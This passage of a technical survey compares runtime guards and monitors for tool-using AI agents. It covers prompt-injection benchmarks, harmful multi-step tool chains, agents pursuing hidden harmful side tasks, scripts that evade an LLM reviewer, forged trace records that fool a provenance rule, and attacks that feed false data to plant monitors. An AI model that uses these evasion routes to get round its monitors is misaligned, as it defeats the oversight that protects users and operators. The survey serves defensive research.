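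Feedback made agents less likely to repeat a blocked call. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 actions without feedback, and 144 at 104 actions with it. Agents still rarely completed an action after it was denied. In many cases they shouldn't have, because the policy prohibited the action or the agent had already done it. In other cases, the agent was trying to use a tool that belonged to the customer.

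LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a denied call, much as C2 could open a valve to 80% instead of refusing to open it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded denials. It found a version that provably satisfied the policy for 88 of the 252 calls denied because of an argument's value, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairs would have helped them finish more tasks.

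LeanGuard's rules didn't cover everything in the written policies. When a language model judged the transcripts against the full policies, it flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and feedback. Some of the remaining flags were mistakes by the judge, which didn't have access to all of LeanGuard's evidence. Others were for behaviour that no LeanGuard rule covered, such as transferring the customer to a human too early.

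### Blocking attacks by withholding permission

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It covered seven of the benchmark's 14 areas, including travel, finance and medicine. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in the request to the agent. In an *indirect* one, they are in something the agent reads, such as an email. LeanGuard reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents also completed far fewer harmless tasks:

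| Area | Harmless tasks completed, before → after | Direct attacks that succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |

The read-only policy in this test let agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything, so they could not book a trip, place a trade or, in the medical tasks, register a patient. Agents kept their success rate in telecom because the harmless tasks there rarely required a change.

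These results are therefore weak evidence for state checks. A simple list of permitted tools that excluded every tool able to change data would probably have blocked most of the same attacks and most of the same useful work. A fairer test would allow the changes each task needs and measure how many attacks still succeed. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only policy overstates the protection.

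DTap shows how often builders fail to declare what a tool will do. People reviewed contracts for 199 tools, each listing the arguments a tool accepts and the effects it has. LeanGuard still stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Almost half were general shell commands. Another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price, and LeanGuard had no price to calculate how much the agent would spend.

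No attack that succeeded despite LeanGuard changed any data through a tool. In 158 of these 289 runs, the guard admitted no tool calls. The agent instead misstated a customer's bill, asked for passport or card details under a false pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Among the travel and customer-service attacks that the benchmark judged only by the agent's reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2% with LeanGuard. A guard on tool calls can keep an agent from fetching some of the information it would use in a harmful reply, but it can't stop the agent from writing one. A PLC doesn't converse with the public, so plant operators don't face this problem with it.

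### Showing agents the state instead of enforcing it

If the guard already knows the state, a simpler option is to give the state to the agent and let the agent decide. Zhang, Kweon and Han compared the options by giving agents a plan for a procurement project whose steps depended on one another. A simulated user then asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again. An agent succeeded only if it carried out every requested and permitted step exactly once, unless the user explicitly ordered a step to be redone, and did nothing else.

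The table shows success rates for plans with ten steps. The two models have 35 and 235 billion parameters.

| What the agent received | 35B, no reasoning | 235B, no reasoning | 235B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction stating what the checklist implied | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a guard that refused wrong steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

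In one run, the 235B agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then did it again. An accurate record was not enough for these models when they ran without reasoning. Stronger models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 of its runs using only the conversation, provided that the plan said each step should happen only once. The experiment did not test whether agents can resist an attacker, which is different from behaving reliably in ordinary work.

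The researchers also built a guard from τ²-bench's airline policy. It raised the 235B agent's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to the 35B agent, because a guard can only help when an agent would otherwise break its rules, and the 35B agent rarely attempted the changes this guard would block.

On PM-Bench, another benchmark, enforcement lowered the 35B agent's success rate to 55%, from 63% without help. The benchmark requires the agent to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to do something it planned earlier. No database field records when that time has come, so the guard relied on a language model's judgement. It refused about 22 of the agent's choices in each run, and 17 of those were correct. State checks are best suited to questions that recorded facts can answer, such as whether an order has shipped.

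### Where the state is kept and who writes the rules

LeanGuard queries the backend before each call and uses rules that a model drafts and people correct. Other guards make different choices. Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) checks a call while the language model is still producing it and has the model try again if the call would break a rule. FORGE (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*) records which messages and results may have influenced each call. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call and its circumstances to a short set of standard facts.

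| Guard | Where the state comes from | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | A snapshot of the backend for each call, plus a log of events | A language model drafts them, and people correct them |
| Agent-C | Backend queries written by the tools' developers, plus a trace of calls and results | Developers, or a language model in one experiment |
| FORGE | A graph of messages, calls and results, plus outside facts such as user roles | The user, or a language model whose translation people must validate |
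| ActGov | A fixed set of facts for each call, some of which a language model fills in | A language model drafts them, a solver checks them, and administrators approve them |

Agent-C is the closest to LeanGuard. One of its rules says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The agent's trace may not contain the original method, so Agent-C runs a query that the tool's developers supplied. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though the rule was in its instructions. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

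The queries give Agent-C current information, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data in the meantime. Agent-C's handling of consent also looks weaker than LeanGuard's. The agent records the customer's approval by calling a tool named action_confirmed, so an agent that is mistaken or influenced by an attacker could presumably record an approval that nobody gave.

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-5's rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Part of this gain comes from counting any run that broke the policy as a failure. An unguarded agent failed if it skipped a required check, even if it finished the customer's task.

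FORGE's graph is a trace in which each new event links to the earlier events that may have affected it. These links also let users write rules that track information through a chain of calls. In one case study, a coding agent could publish its changes only after security scans had covered every recent edit, so a scan from before the last edit would not count. Users write these rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.

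For facts about the world, FORGE relies more than Agent-C does on what has already passed through the agent's tools. Its τ²-bench retail rules take an order's payment method from an earlier lookup of the order, whereas Agent-C queries the backend when the agent proposes the refund. Like LeanGuard's guarantee, FORGE's holds only if the guard intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts.

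Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three models stronger than those in the LeanGuard study: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FORGE raised their average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline improvement came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. A wrongful booking or refund usually makes the task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. Stronger models may make better use of that chance, which could explain why FORGE improved success while LeanGuard slightly reduced it. However, the two guards also enforced different rules.

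ActGov keeps the least detail. Its facts include whether the user's task permits the tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and whether the agent still needs an approval. Software computes some of these directly, but a language model has to extract others from text. Each fact has only a few possible values, so before deployment a solver can search every combination for one that the rules allow but a stated safety property forbids. If it finds one, the language model revises the rules. The search can't detect facts that the language model gets wrong while the agent is running.

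ActGov's rules also depend heavily on the tasks used to write them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 76.7% of harmless tasks without a guard and 60.0% with rules developed on similar tasks. With rules developed on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, it completed 10.0%. No attacks succeeded under the transferred rules, but the rules blocked so much ordinary work that the guard would have been of little use. A company adopting new tools would probably have to repeat much of the drafting and review, just as engineers have to build a new model for each plant.

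## Permitted actions that do harm in combination

An agent can destroy a document through three calls that most owners would permit. It compresses the document into an archive, deletes the original because the archive now contains it, and later deletes all archives to free disk space. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this example from a corpus built for testing agents and their defences. The corpus has 483 cases, made up of 1,352 exchanges between a user, an agent and its tools, in settings such as banking, travel and office work. In every case, the harm becomes apparent only at the last call.

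Flaws that involve several tools seem to be common. Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool (cited in Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*).

### Counting recoverable copies

A guard can prevent the loss of the document by tracking one number, c, the count of its recoverable copies. The state model needs a rule for how each call changes c:

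- Compressing the document adds a copy: c′ = c + 1.
- Deleting one file that contains the document removes a copy: c′ = c − 1.
- Deleting every file of a certain type removes m copies, where m is the number of matching files that contain the document: c′ = c − m.

As with the project folder, the invariant is that at least one copy remains, so the guard blocks any call that would make c less than one.

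| Step | Call | Copies before | Copies after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compress the document | 1 | 2 | Allow |
| 2 | Delete the original | 2 | 1 | Allow |
| 3 | Delete all archives | 1 | 0 | Block |

The third call doesn't name the document, so the guard has to turn "all archives" into a list of files and track what each one contains. Mistakes in the state model can make the guard block harmless actions or allow harmful ones. If the model lacks the rule that compression makes a copy, the guard will block step 2 even though that step is harmless. If the model counts a damaged archive as a copy, the guard will allow step 2 and the document will be lost one step earlier than in the table. Copies in the same place can also disappear together, as PocketOS's database and backups did.

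These deletions do the same damage in either order, unlike the two valves that must never be open together. If the agent deletes the archives first and the original second, the count still goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the guard blocks the deletion of the original. If someone instead extracts the document from the archive after step 2, the count rises to two again, and the guard allows the agent to delete the archives. A rule against the sequence "compress, delete, delete archives" would block this harmless version too.

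Sometimes the owner does want every copy deleted. The policy can allow this with a confirmation specific to that document, like the one LeanGuard requires for an exchange.

### Checking results instead of sequences

An agent with 20 tools can call them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million different five-step sequences, even ignoring differences in arguments. A guard that relied on a list of dangerous sequences would have to classify each one, and a sixth step would raise the total to 64 million. A guard that tracks the number of copies needs only five checks in a five-step run, because it doesn't matter how the document came to have one copy left.

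The document has at least one copy at the start, and the guard allows a call only if at least one will remain afterwards, so at least one copy remains after any number of allowed calls in any order. An engineer has to describe how each of the 20 tools affects the number of copies, but doesn't have to judge combinations of tools.

This works only if the state holds every relevant fact. One way to find a missing fact is to look for two histories that produce the same record, where the same next call is safe after one and harmful after the other. Suppose the archive has a password that nobody remembers. The record shows two copies after step 1, as it would for an ordinary archive, but deleting the original now leaves no copy that anyone can open. The state therefore needs to include whether anyone can open each copy. The count also doesn't include who can read the copies, so compressing a confidential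 document into a public folder raises c to two and passes the check.

Another approach is to decide at the start of a session which tools an agent may use together, as Schneider and colleagues' system DSCC does. Each tool's policy sets, among other things, how sensitive its data may be, whether that data may leave the organisation, and which parts of the network the tool may run in. DSCC combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each setting, and refuses the session if the result is contradictory.

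DSCC has to check the whole set of tools together, because three tools can conflict even when every pair is acceptable. Suppose the first may run in network zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three.

The method is cheap, but it blocks a lot. With the 16 policies in the researchers' catalogue, DSCC's default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets a tool handle data above its own classification if the data stays inside the organisation, rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, so they don't show how many attacks DSCC would stop or how much useful work it would prevent. A check of this kind is also a poor fit for the lost document. Any agent that manages files needs to compress and delete them, and at the start of the session nobody knows which file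 will be down to its last copy. (DSCC does track the sensitivity of data during the session, and can end the session if the next call would break the policy.)

### Access that depends on earlier access

Financial firms faced a similar problem with people long before AI agents. An analyst may advise an oil company or its competitor, but shouldn't have inside knowledge of both. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal rule. It groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A table, N, records which user has opened which file.

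Let y be the company that a file concerns and x the class to which that company belongs. A user may open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened:

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

In words, an analyst may open a file only if each file they opened earlier comes from the same company or from a different class. A new analyst may open the files of Oil Company A, Oil Company B or Bank A. After opening a file from Oil Company A, the analyst may still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's. The request for Oil Company B's file is the same before and after, and only N has changed.

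The read rule alone doesn't prevent information from moving indirectly. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into a Bank A file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule, which lets a user write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential files about any other company.

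The write rule closes the gap but severely limits writing. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that a user can write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler proposes adding new walls as information moves, so that the conflicts follow the data. An AI agent that works for several clients would soon run into the original restriction, because it could write nothing after reading files from two of them.

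### Following data through copies

The analysts' problem is data flow. An agent reads a secret, copies it to another file and sends that file to someone outside. This is harder to check than a copy count because the harm depends on where the file's contents came from, which its name and size may not show. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a small case with two tools, one that queries a database and one that manages GitHub projects. The guard permits each tool separately but denies use of the GitHub tool after the database tool, because database records would flow to an outside service.

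The simplest data-flow rule forbids a program from sending any message after it has read any file. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses this rule as an example of a policy whose monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened. But a coding agent reads files constantly, so under this rule it could send almost nothing.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that tracks individual files instead. Each file has a confidentiality label, ranging from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site, but not the company's server inventory.

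| Command | Report's label before | Report's label after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character. Tether distinguishes them because copying a file also copies its label. It keeps a second kind of label, T, for the agent itself, which records the most sensitive data the agent has read. Leaving out some details about folders, the main rules are:

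- Copying file a to file b: label(b) = label(a)
- Combining several files into b: label(b) = the highest of their labels
- The agent reading a: T = the higher of T and label(a)
- The agent writing to b: label(b) = the higher of label(b) and T

The agent can upload a file to an unapproved site only if both T and the file's label are Public. Copying a file leaves T unchanged, because the contents never reach the language model. The agent can therefore move a sensitive file and still upload an unrelated public one. Labels also carry over through temporary files, so one rule covers a chain of any number of copies.

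Shell commands make these rules hard to apply. For example, "python report.py" names one file, but the script might open hundreds and contact a server. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, where changes don't affect the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write a file or use the network. A proxy holds outgoing network requests in the meantime. Tether translates the recorded calls and held requests into 11 basic actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

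This lets the guard project the next state for a tool whose effects nobody could declare in advance. However, system calls show which files a program opened, not which bytes it used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, they ran the same recordings through Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews the agent's actions.

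| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup, a weakness that tracing is meant to fix. But on LinuxArena alone, Auto Mode with Tether's policy blocked 98.6% of harmful runs and only 1.7% of harmless ones, while Tether blocked 100% and 5.0%. A company that cares a lot about avoiding interruptions might reasonably prefer Auto Mode with that policy there.

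The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs required a judgement about content that no data-flow rule can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted source file was malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can block these outright or ask the user, but it can't yet follow data through them. The researchers also refined their 24-rule policy by trying drafts on benchmark recordings, so a policy for new tasks would probably block more harmless work at first.

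Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven were for contacting sites that the task hadn't listed. An owner might well want to know about those 57. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files too. Tether then treats the agent as having read those files and blocks what it does next.

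### What a monitor of one run can enforce

More detailed tracing would remove some of those 17 false alarms. But a monitor that observes a single run can't separate leaks from harmless messages perfectly, however good its tracing is. The reason comes from Fred Schneider's analysis of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Schneider proved that they can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

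1. Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone, and not on what the system might have done in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies *safety properties*. Examples include "at least one copy remains" and the Chinese Wall's read rule. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control in general as another example.

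A monitor can't enforce a promise that something good will eventually happen, which is not a safety property. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller may do nothing. Similarly, a guard can stop an agent from issuing a second refund but can't make it issue the first. A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the database", because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

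Safety properties are easy to combine because two monitors running together enforce both policies, so one engineer can write the copy rule and another the access rule. Each policy still depends on a complete list of the relevant actions. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a rule about sending must cover them all. Tracing system calls, as Tether does, is one way to meet that requirement without listing every command.

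Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose a secret file contains either "yes" or "no", and two systems read it and then send a message:

| | File contains "yes" | File contains "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First system | Sends "done" | Sends "done" |
| Second system | Sends "done" | Sends "failed" |

The first system always sends "done", so its message leaks nothing. The second sends "done" only when the file contains "yes", so its message reveals the contents. When the file does contain "yes", both systems produce the same trace, in which they read the file and send "done". A monitor has to give both runs the same verdict, because the systems differ only in what they would have sent if the file had contained "no".

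Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, argue that some policies, such as *noninterference*, can't be checked one execution trace at a time. Noninterference requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. To decide whether one trace is acceptable, an evaluator also has to know whether the system could produce the matching trace without the high-clearance actions. They call a policy about a whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. "No network message after a file read" is an ordinary property because an evaluator can check each trace on its own.

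A monitor can therefore only enforce a substitute for an information-flow policy. A substitute strict enough to stop every leak also stops some harmless runs, such as the first system's "done", while a looser one lets some leaks through. Tether's labels are a compromise between the two. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't guarantee noninterference or fully control the information an agent reveals through its choice of actions.

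Adding restrictions to a system can also make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the system can output only the secret bit, every output reveals the secret. A guard that blocks some of an agent's actions could in principle leak secret data in a similar way, if an outsider can tell what it blocked and the decision to block depended on that data.

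### Temporal rules on recorded runs

Checking a rule about earlier events also requires a trace that records those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing recordings of agents are detailed enough. They used *metric first-order temporal logic*, a language for stating which events must come before others, how recently, and concerning which objects. The existing program MonPoly reads a trace and reports each violation.

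The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The first rule is:

for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time

They applied the rules to the STAC chains and to recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. The AgentDojo figures are for agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with no defence.

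| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs in banking | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |

For STAC, "flagged" means that the agent broke a rule at the final, harmful step. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the last harmful call, so a guard would have had time to intervene. But a benign block rate of 29.3% is too high for a guard that stops calls automatically, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules only to choose runs for a person to review. STAC has no harmless runs, so its 71.8% has no matching false-alarm rate.

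The detection rates also provide little evidence about temporal logic. No AgentDojo trace contains an approval, so checking for "risky action without approval" is the same as checking for "risky action", and a list of keywords would have given the same results. This explains the banking figure, because attackers and customers both want to move money.

The compressed document shows the same weakness. Without an approval in the trace, the first rule would flag both the deletion of the original and the deletion of the archives, even though a copy of the document remains after the original is deleted. The copy-count rule would stop only the deletion of the archives. To apply it, a monitor would need the state before and after each call, which none of these recordings includes.

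Better software for reading the traces wouldn't recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve anything later. STAC users send several messages, but only three of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo and STAC with 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test LeanGuard. τ-bench agents must ask before changing a customer's data, and 52.5% of the runs contain an explicit permission before the change. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well they are detected.

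The AgentDojo and STAC recordings also have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "export data only if the user consented in the past 24 hours." The researchers wrote their own short logs instead, in which MonPoly correctly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These tests confirm that the rule works as written, but not that it would catch real attacks. The researchers propose that future recordings include 12 fields for each event, including the time, the approval, the session, and the state before and after.

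### Where a payee's name came from

AgentDojo's traces do often show who would receive a payment, so Kekatos and colleagues could write a narrower rule for banking. It flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in the customer's earlier account records, rather than flagging every transfer. This is a *provenance* rule, because it depends on where a value came from. The table compares it with the general rule about money, applied by itself.

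| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfers to unknown payees | 70% | 6 of 25 |

With only 25 harmless runs, the improvement could be luck, so the researchers pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. The narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for emails, which flagged only recipients missing from the user's contacts and calendar, lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

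The first version of these rules treated a payee as known if the name appeared anywhere in the trace in the format of an account record. An attacker can write some of the text in the trace, and so could forge such a record. When the researchers simulated this, 94% of the flagged banking attacks and 99% of the flagged email attacks passed as legitimate.

The repair tied each value to the lookup that produced it. A payee now counts as known only if the account system returned the name in response to the agent's own request. Under the same simulated attacks, none of the flagged runs passed, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controls the account system could still defeat the rule.

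The weak and repaired rules gave identical results when no attacker targeted the monitor. A benchmark of fixed attacks would have given them equal scores, just as testing with random sensor errors can make a weak plant detector look perfect.

### Chains split across sessions and agents

Suppose one agent compresses the document and deletes the original on Monday, and another deletes all archives on Friday. The second agent's trace contains a single routine call. A monitor that reads each trace separately will pass both runs. A guard that stores the copy count with the document, or queries the storage system before each deletion, will block Friday's call just as it would block the third step of a single run.

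Brewer and Nash dealt with a version of this problem by having the table N record each human user's history. If each combination of user and program had its own history, an analyst could read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. The equivalent for AI agents would be to attach the history to the person or organisation they work for, so that a new session or helper agent doesn't start with an empty history.

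Where the check runs also matters. Schneider notes that if all the events a policy concerns occur in one component, enforcing the policy there takes less overhead and requires trust in that component alone. The storage system handles every deletion, whichever agent requests it, so it is a natural place to enforce the copy rule. It would have to process deletions one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each delete one of the last two copies at the same moment.

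Some researchers instead check the whole plan before any agent starts its part. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues report that such a check, combined with data-flow rules, caught all ten confirmed cases in which every subtask had passed when checked separately. However, a case counted as confirmed only if the plan check had already flagged it.

No single component plays the storage system's role for data flow. Tether keeps its labels with the files, so a second agent under the same monitor could inherit them. But each agent has its own T, the label for what it has read. If one agent describes a secret to another in a message, the message has to carry the first agent's T, or the second agent will appear to have read nothing sensitive. Sistla and colleagues leave the case of agents that create other agents to future work. DSCC tracks sensitivity by session and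 lets an operator set a new session's starting level. That could carry over the restriction from an earlier session, as long as something records which data the new session received.

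## When the state record is incomplete, out of date or forged

A guard that counts copies protects a document only if the count is right. A state model can be wrong in four ways:

- A *missing variable* is a relevant fact that the model leaves out, such as whether anyone knows an archive's password.
- A *wrong effect rule* misdescribes what an action does.
- A *stale value* was correct when the monitor recorded it but has changed since.
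- A *falsified observation* is a false reading or reply that an attacker supplied.

Any of these can make a guard miss harm or block harmless work:

| Error | How it could lose the last copy | How it could block a harmless deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Nobody can open the archive that the guard counts as a copy | A backup service holds a copy that the record doesn't include |
| Wrong effect rule | The model assumes that deleted files go to the trash, but the tool erases them | The model assumes that the tool erases files, but they go to the trash |
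| Stale value | A colleague deleted the other copy an hour ago | A colleague made another copy an hour ago |
| Falsified observation | An attacker reports a copy that doesn't exist | An attacker hides a copy that does exist |

A missing variable is more likely to hide harm than to cause a false alarm. Engineers usually write a safety policy as a list of conditions that must all hold, so leaving one out makes the policy easier to satisfy. Omissions cause false alarms only when they leave out an exception, such as the extra backup. An attacker who falsifies observations will usually want the guard to miss something, though a flood of false alarms could also persuade staff to switch the guard off. Wrong effect rules and stale values can easily cause either mistake.

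Safety engineers use similar categories. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established hazard analysis method to people who supervise AI systems. A supervisor may misunderstand how the system works or how it will respond to a command, and the feedback may be incorrect, missing, delayed or manipulated. An automated guard depends on its model and its feedback in the same way.

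### Which components a plant monitor must trust

In a plant, an attacker may control the sensor, the actuator, the PLC or several of them. Urbina and colleagues worked out when a monitor can still detect the attack, assuming that it reads the traffic between the PLC and the field equipment:

| Trustworthy components | Can the monitor detect an attack on the rest? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PLC and actuator | Yes | The false readings don't fit the commands |
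| PLC and sensor | Yes | The readings show that the plant isn't following the commands |
| Sensor and actuator | Yes | The PLC's commands don't fit the readings |
| Sensor only | Yes, except for zero-dynamics attacks | The readings show most effects of the attack |
| PLC only | Not reliably | False readings can hide what the actuator is doing |
| Actuator only | Not reliably | False readings can make a harmful command look correct |

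If an attacker holds the tank's inlet valve open after the PLC orders it to close, a working sensor shows the level still rising. An attacker who also controls the sensor can make the reported level stop rising when it should, so the monitor receives the same data as it would if the valve had closed. An attacker who controls the sensor and the PLC can instead report a nearly empty tank and order the inlet to open, as a correct PLC would at that level.

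A *zero-dynamics attack* changes the plant's state without changing any reading. For example, if one meter measures the combined volume in two tanks, an attacker can pump water from one tank to the other, and the reading won't change until the receiving tank overflows. Not every plant is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

A monitor can also miss an attack if it watches only the supervisory network, because an infected PLC can send normal-looking values there while sending harmful commands to the machinery, as Stuxnet did. The supervisory network is convenient to monitor because its switches can usually copy traffic to the monitor. Monitoring closer to the equipment takes more work. At SWaT, the messages between PLCs and field devices contained raw numbers without units, in a format the manufacturer had not published, so Urbina and colleagues had to reconstruct the format from recorded traffic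 and electrical drawings.

### False data that fits the model

Even with a trustworthy PLC and actuator, a monitor can't detect every false reading. Suppose the 1,000-litre tank's sensor reports 200 litres too little from the moment the monitor starts. The true level is 600 litres and the reported level is 400. After a minute with the inlet open, the true level is 650 and the reported level is 450. The model also predicts 450, so the residual is zero, and it stays at zero for as long as the error lasts. The state check uses the same false level, so it will still show 200 litres of free space when the tank is full.

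Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove the general result for linear models. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t from a plant that started in state x and is under attack u. The attack is undetectable if and only if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which, at every time t:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

The zero means there is no attack. In the example, x₁ is 600 litres, x₂ is 400 litres, and the attack u subtracts 200 litres from every reading. The readings are identical to those from a normal tank that started at 400 litres, so no analysis of them can reveal the attack.

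Checking the plant's behaviour over time makes an attacker's job much harder. A *static monitor* compares only readings taken at the same moment, so it misses every attack that changes the plant without tampering with the sensors. A *dynamic monitor* also checks whether readings change as they should from one moment to the next, so it can detect many of these attacks.

An *active monitor* injects a test signal, such as a short pulse from a pump. An old recording doesn't contain the response to a new pulse, so the signal can expose a replay attack, which every detector in Blakely's experiment missed. It doesn't expose the sensor that reads 200 litres low, because the pulse changes the true and reported levels by the same amount. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if a linear system permits undetectable attacks, adding a test signal does not rule them out. Their theorem assumes an attacker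 who knows the model and the plant's full state, so it limits what a monitor can guarantee but doesn't predict what a typical intruder will achieve.

The power-grid attack that leaves the residual unchanged is another case of false data that fits the model. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) stresses that the attack would be difficult to carry out. The attacker would need the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker would also have to alter readings from meters that are often in protected places, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

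Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid, but a more realistic model has the same problem. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends their argument to the nonlinear equations for alternating current. It describes the residual as the distance between the reported readings and the nearest set of readings that the physics allows. Physically possible false readings therefore have a residual of zero, apart from noise, however the attacker produced them. Detecting them requires evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as a second level meter on a separate connection.

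A forger faces fewer constraints in software than in a physical plant. A false water level has to be consistent with what the pumps are doing, but a database field that marks a refund as approved may not have to agree with anything else. Even if the database is secure, the guard's information may be out of date or leave out something important.

### Changes between the check and the action

An agent may read a record, then reason for several seconds or wait hours for approval before acting. If the record changes in the meantime, the agent acts on a stale value. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap.

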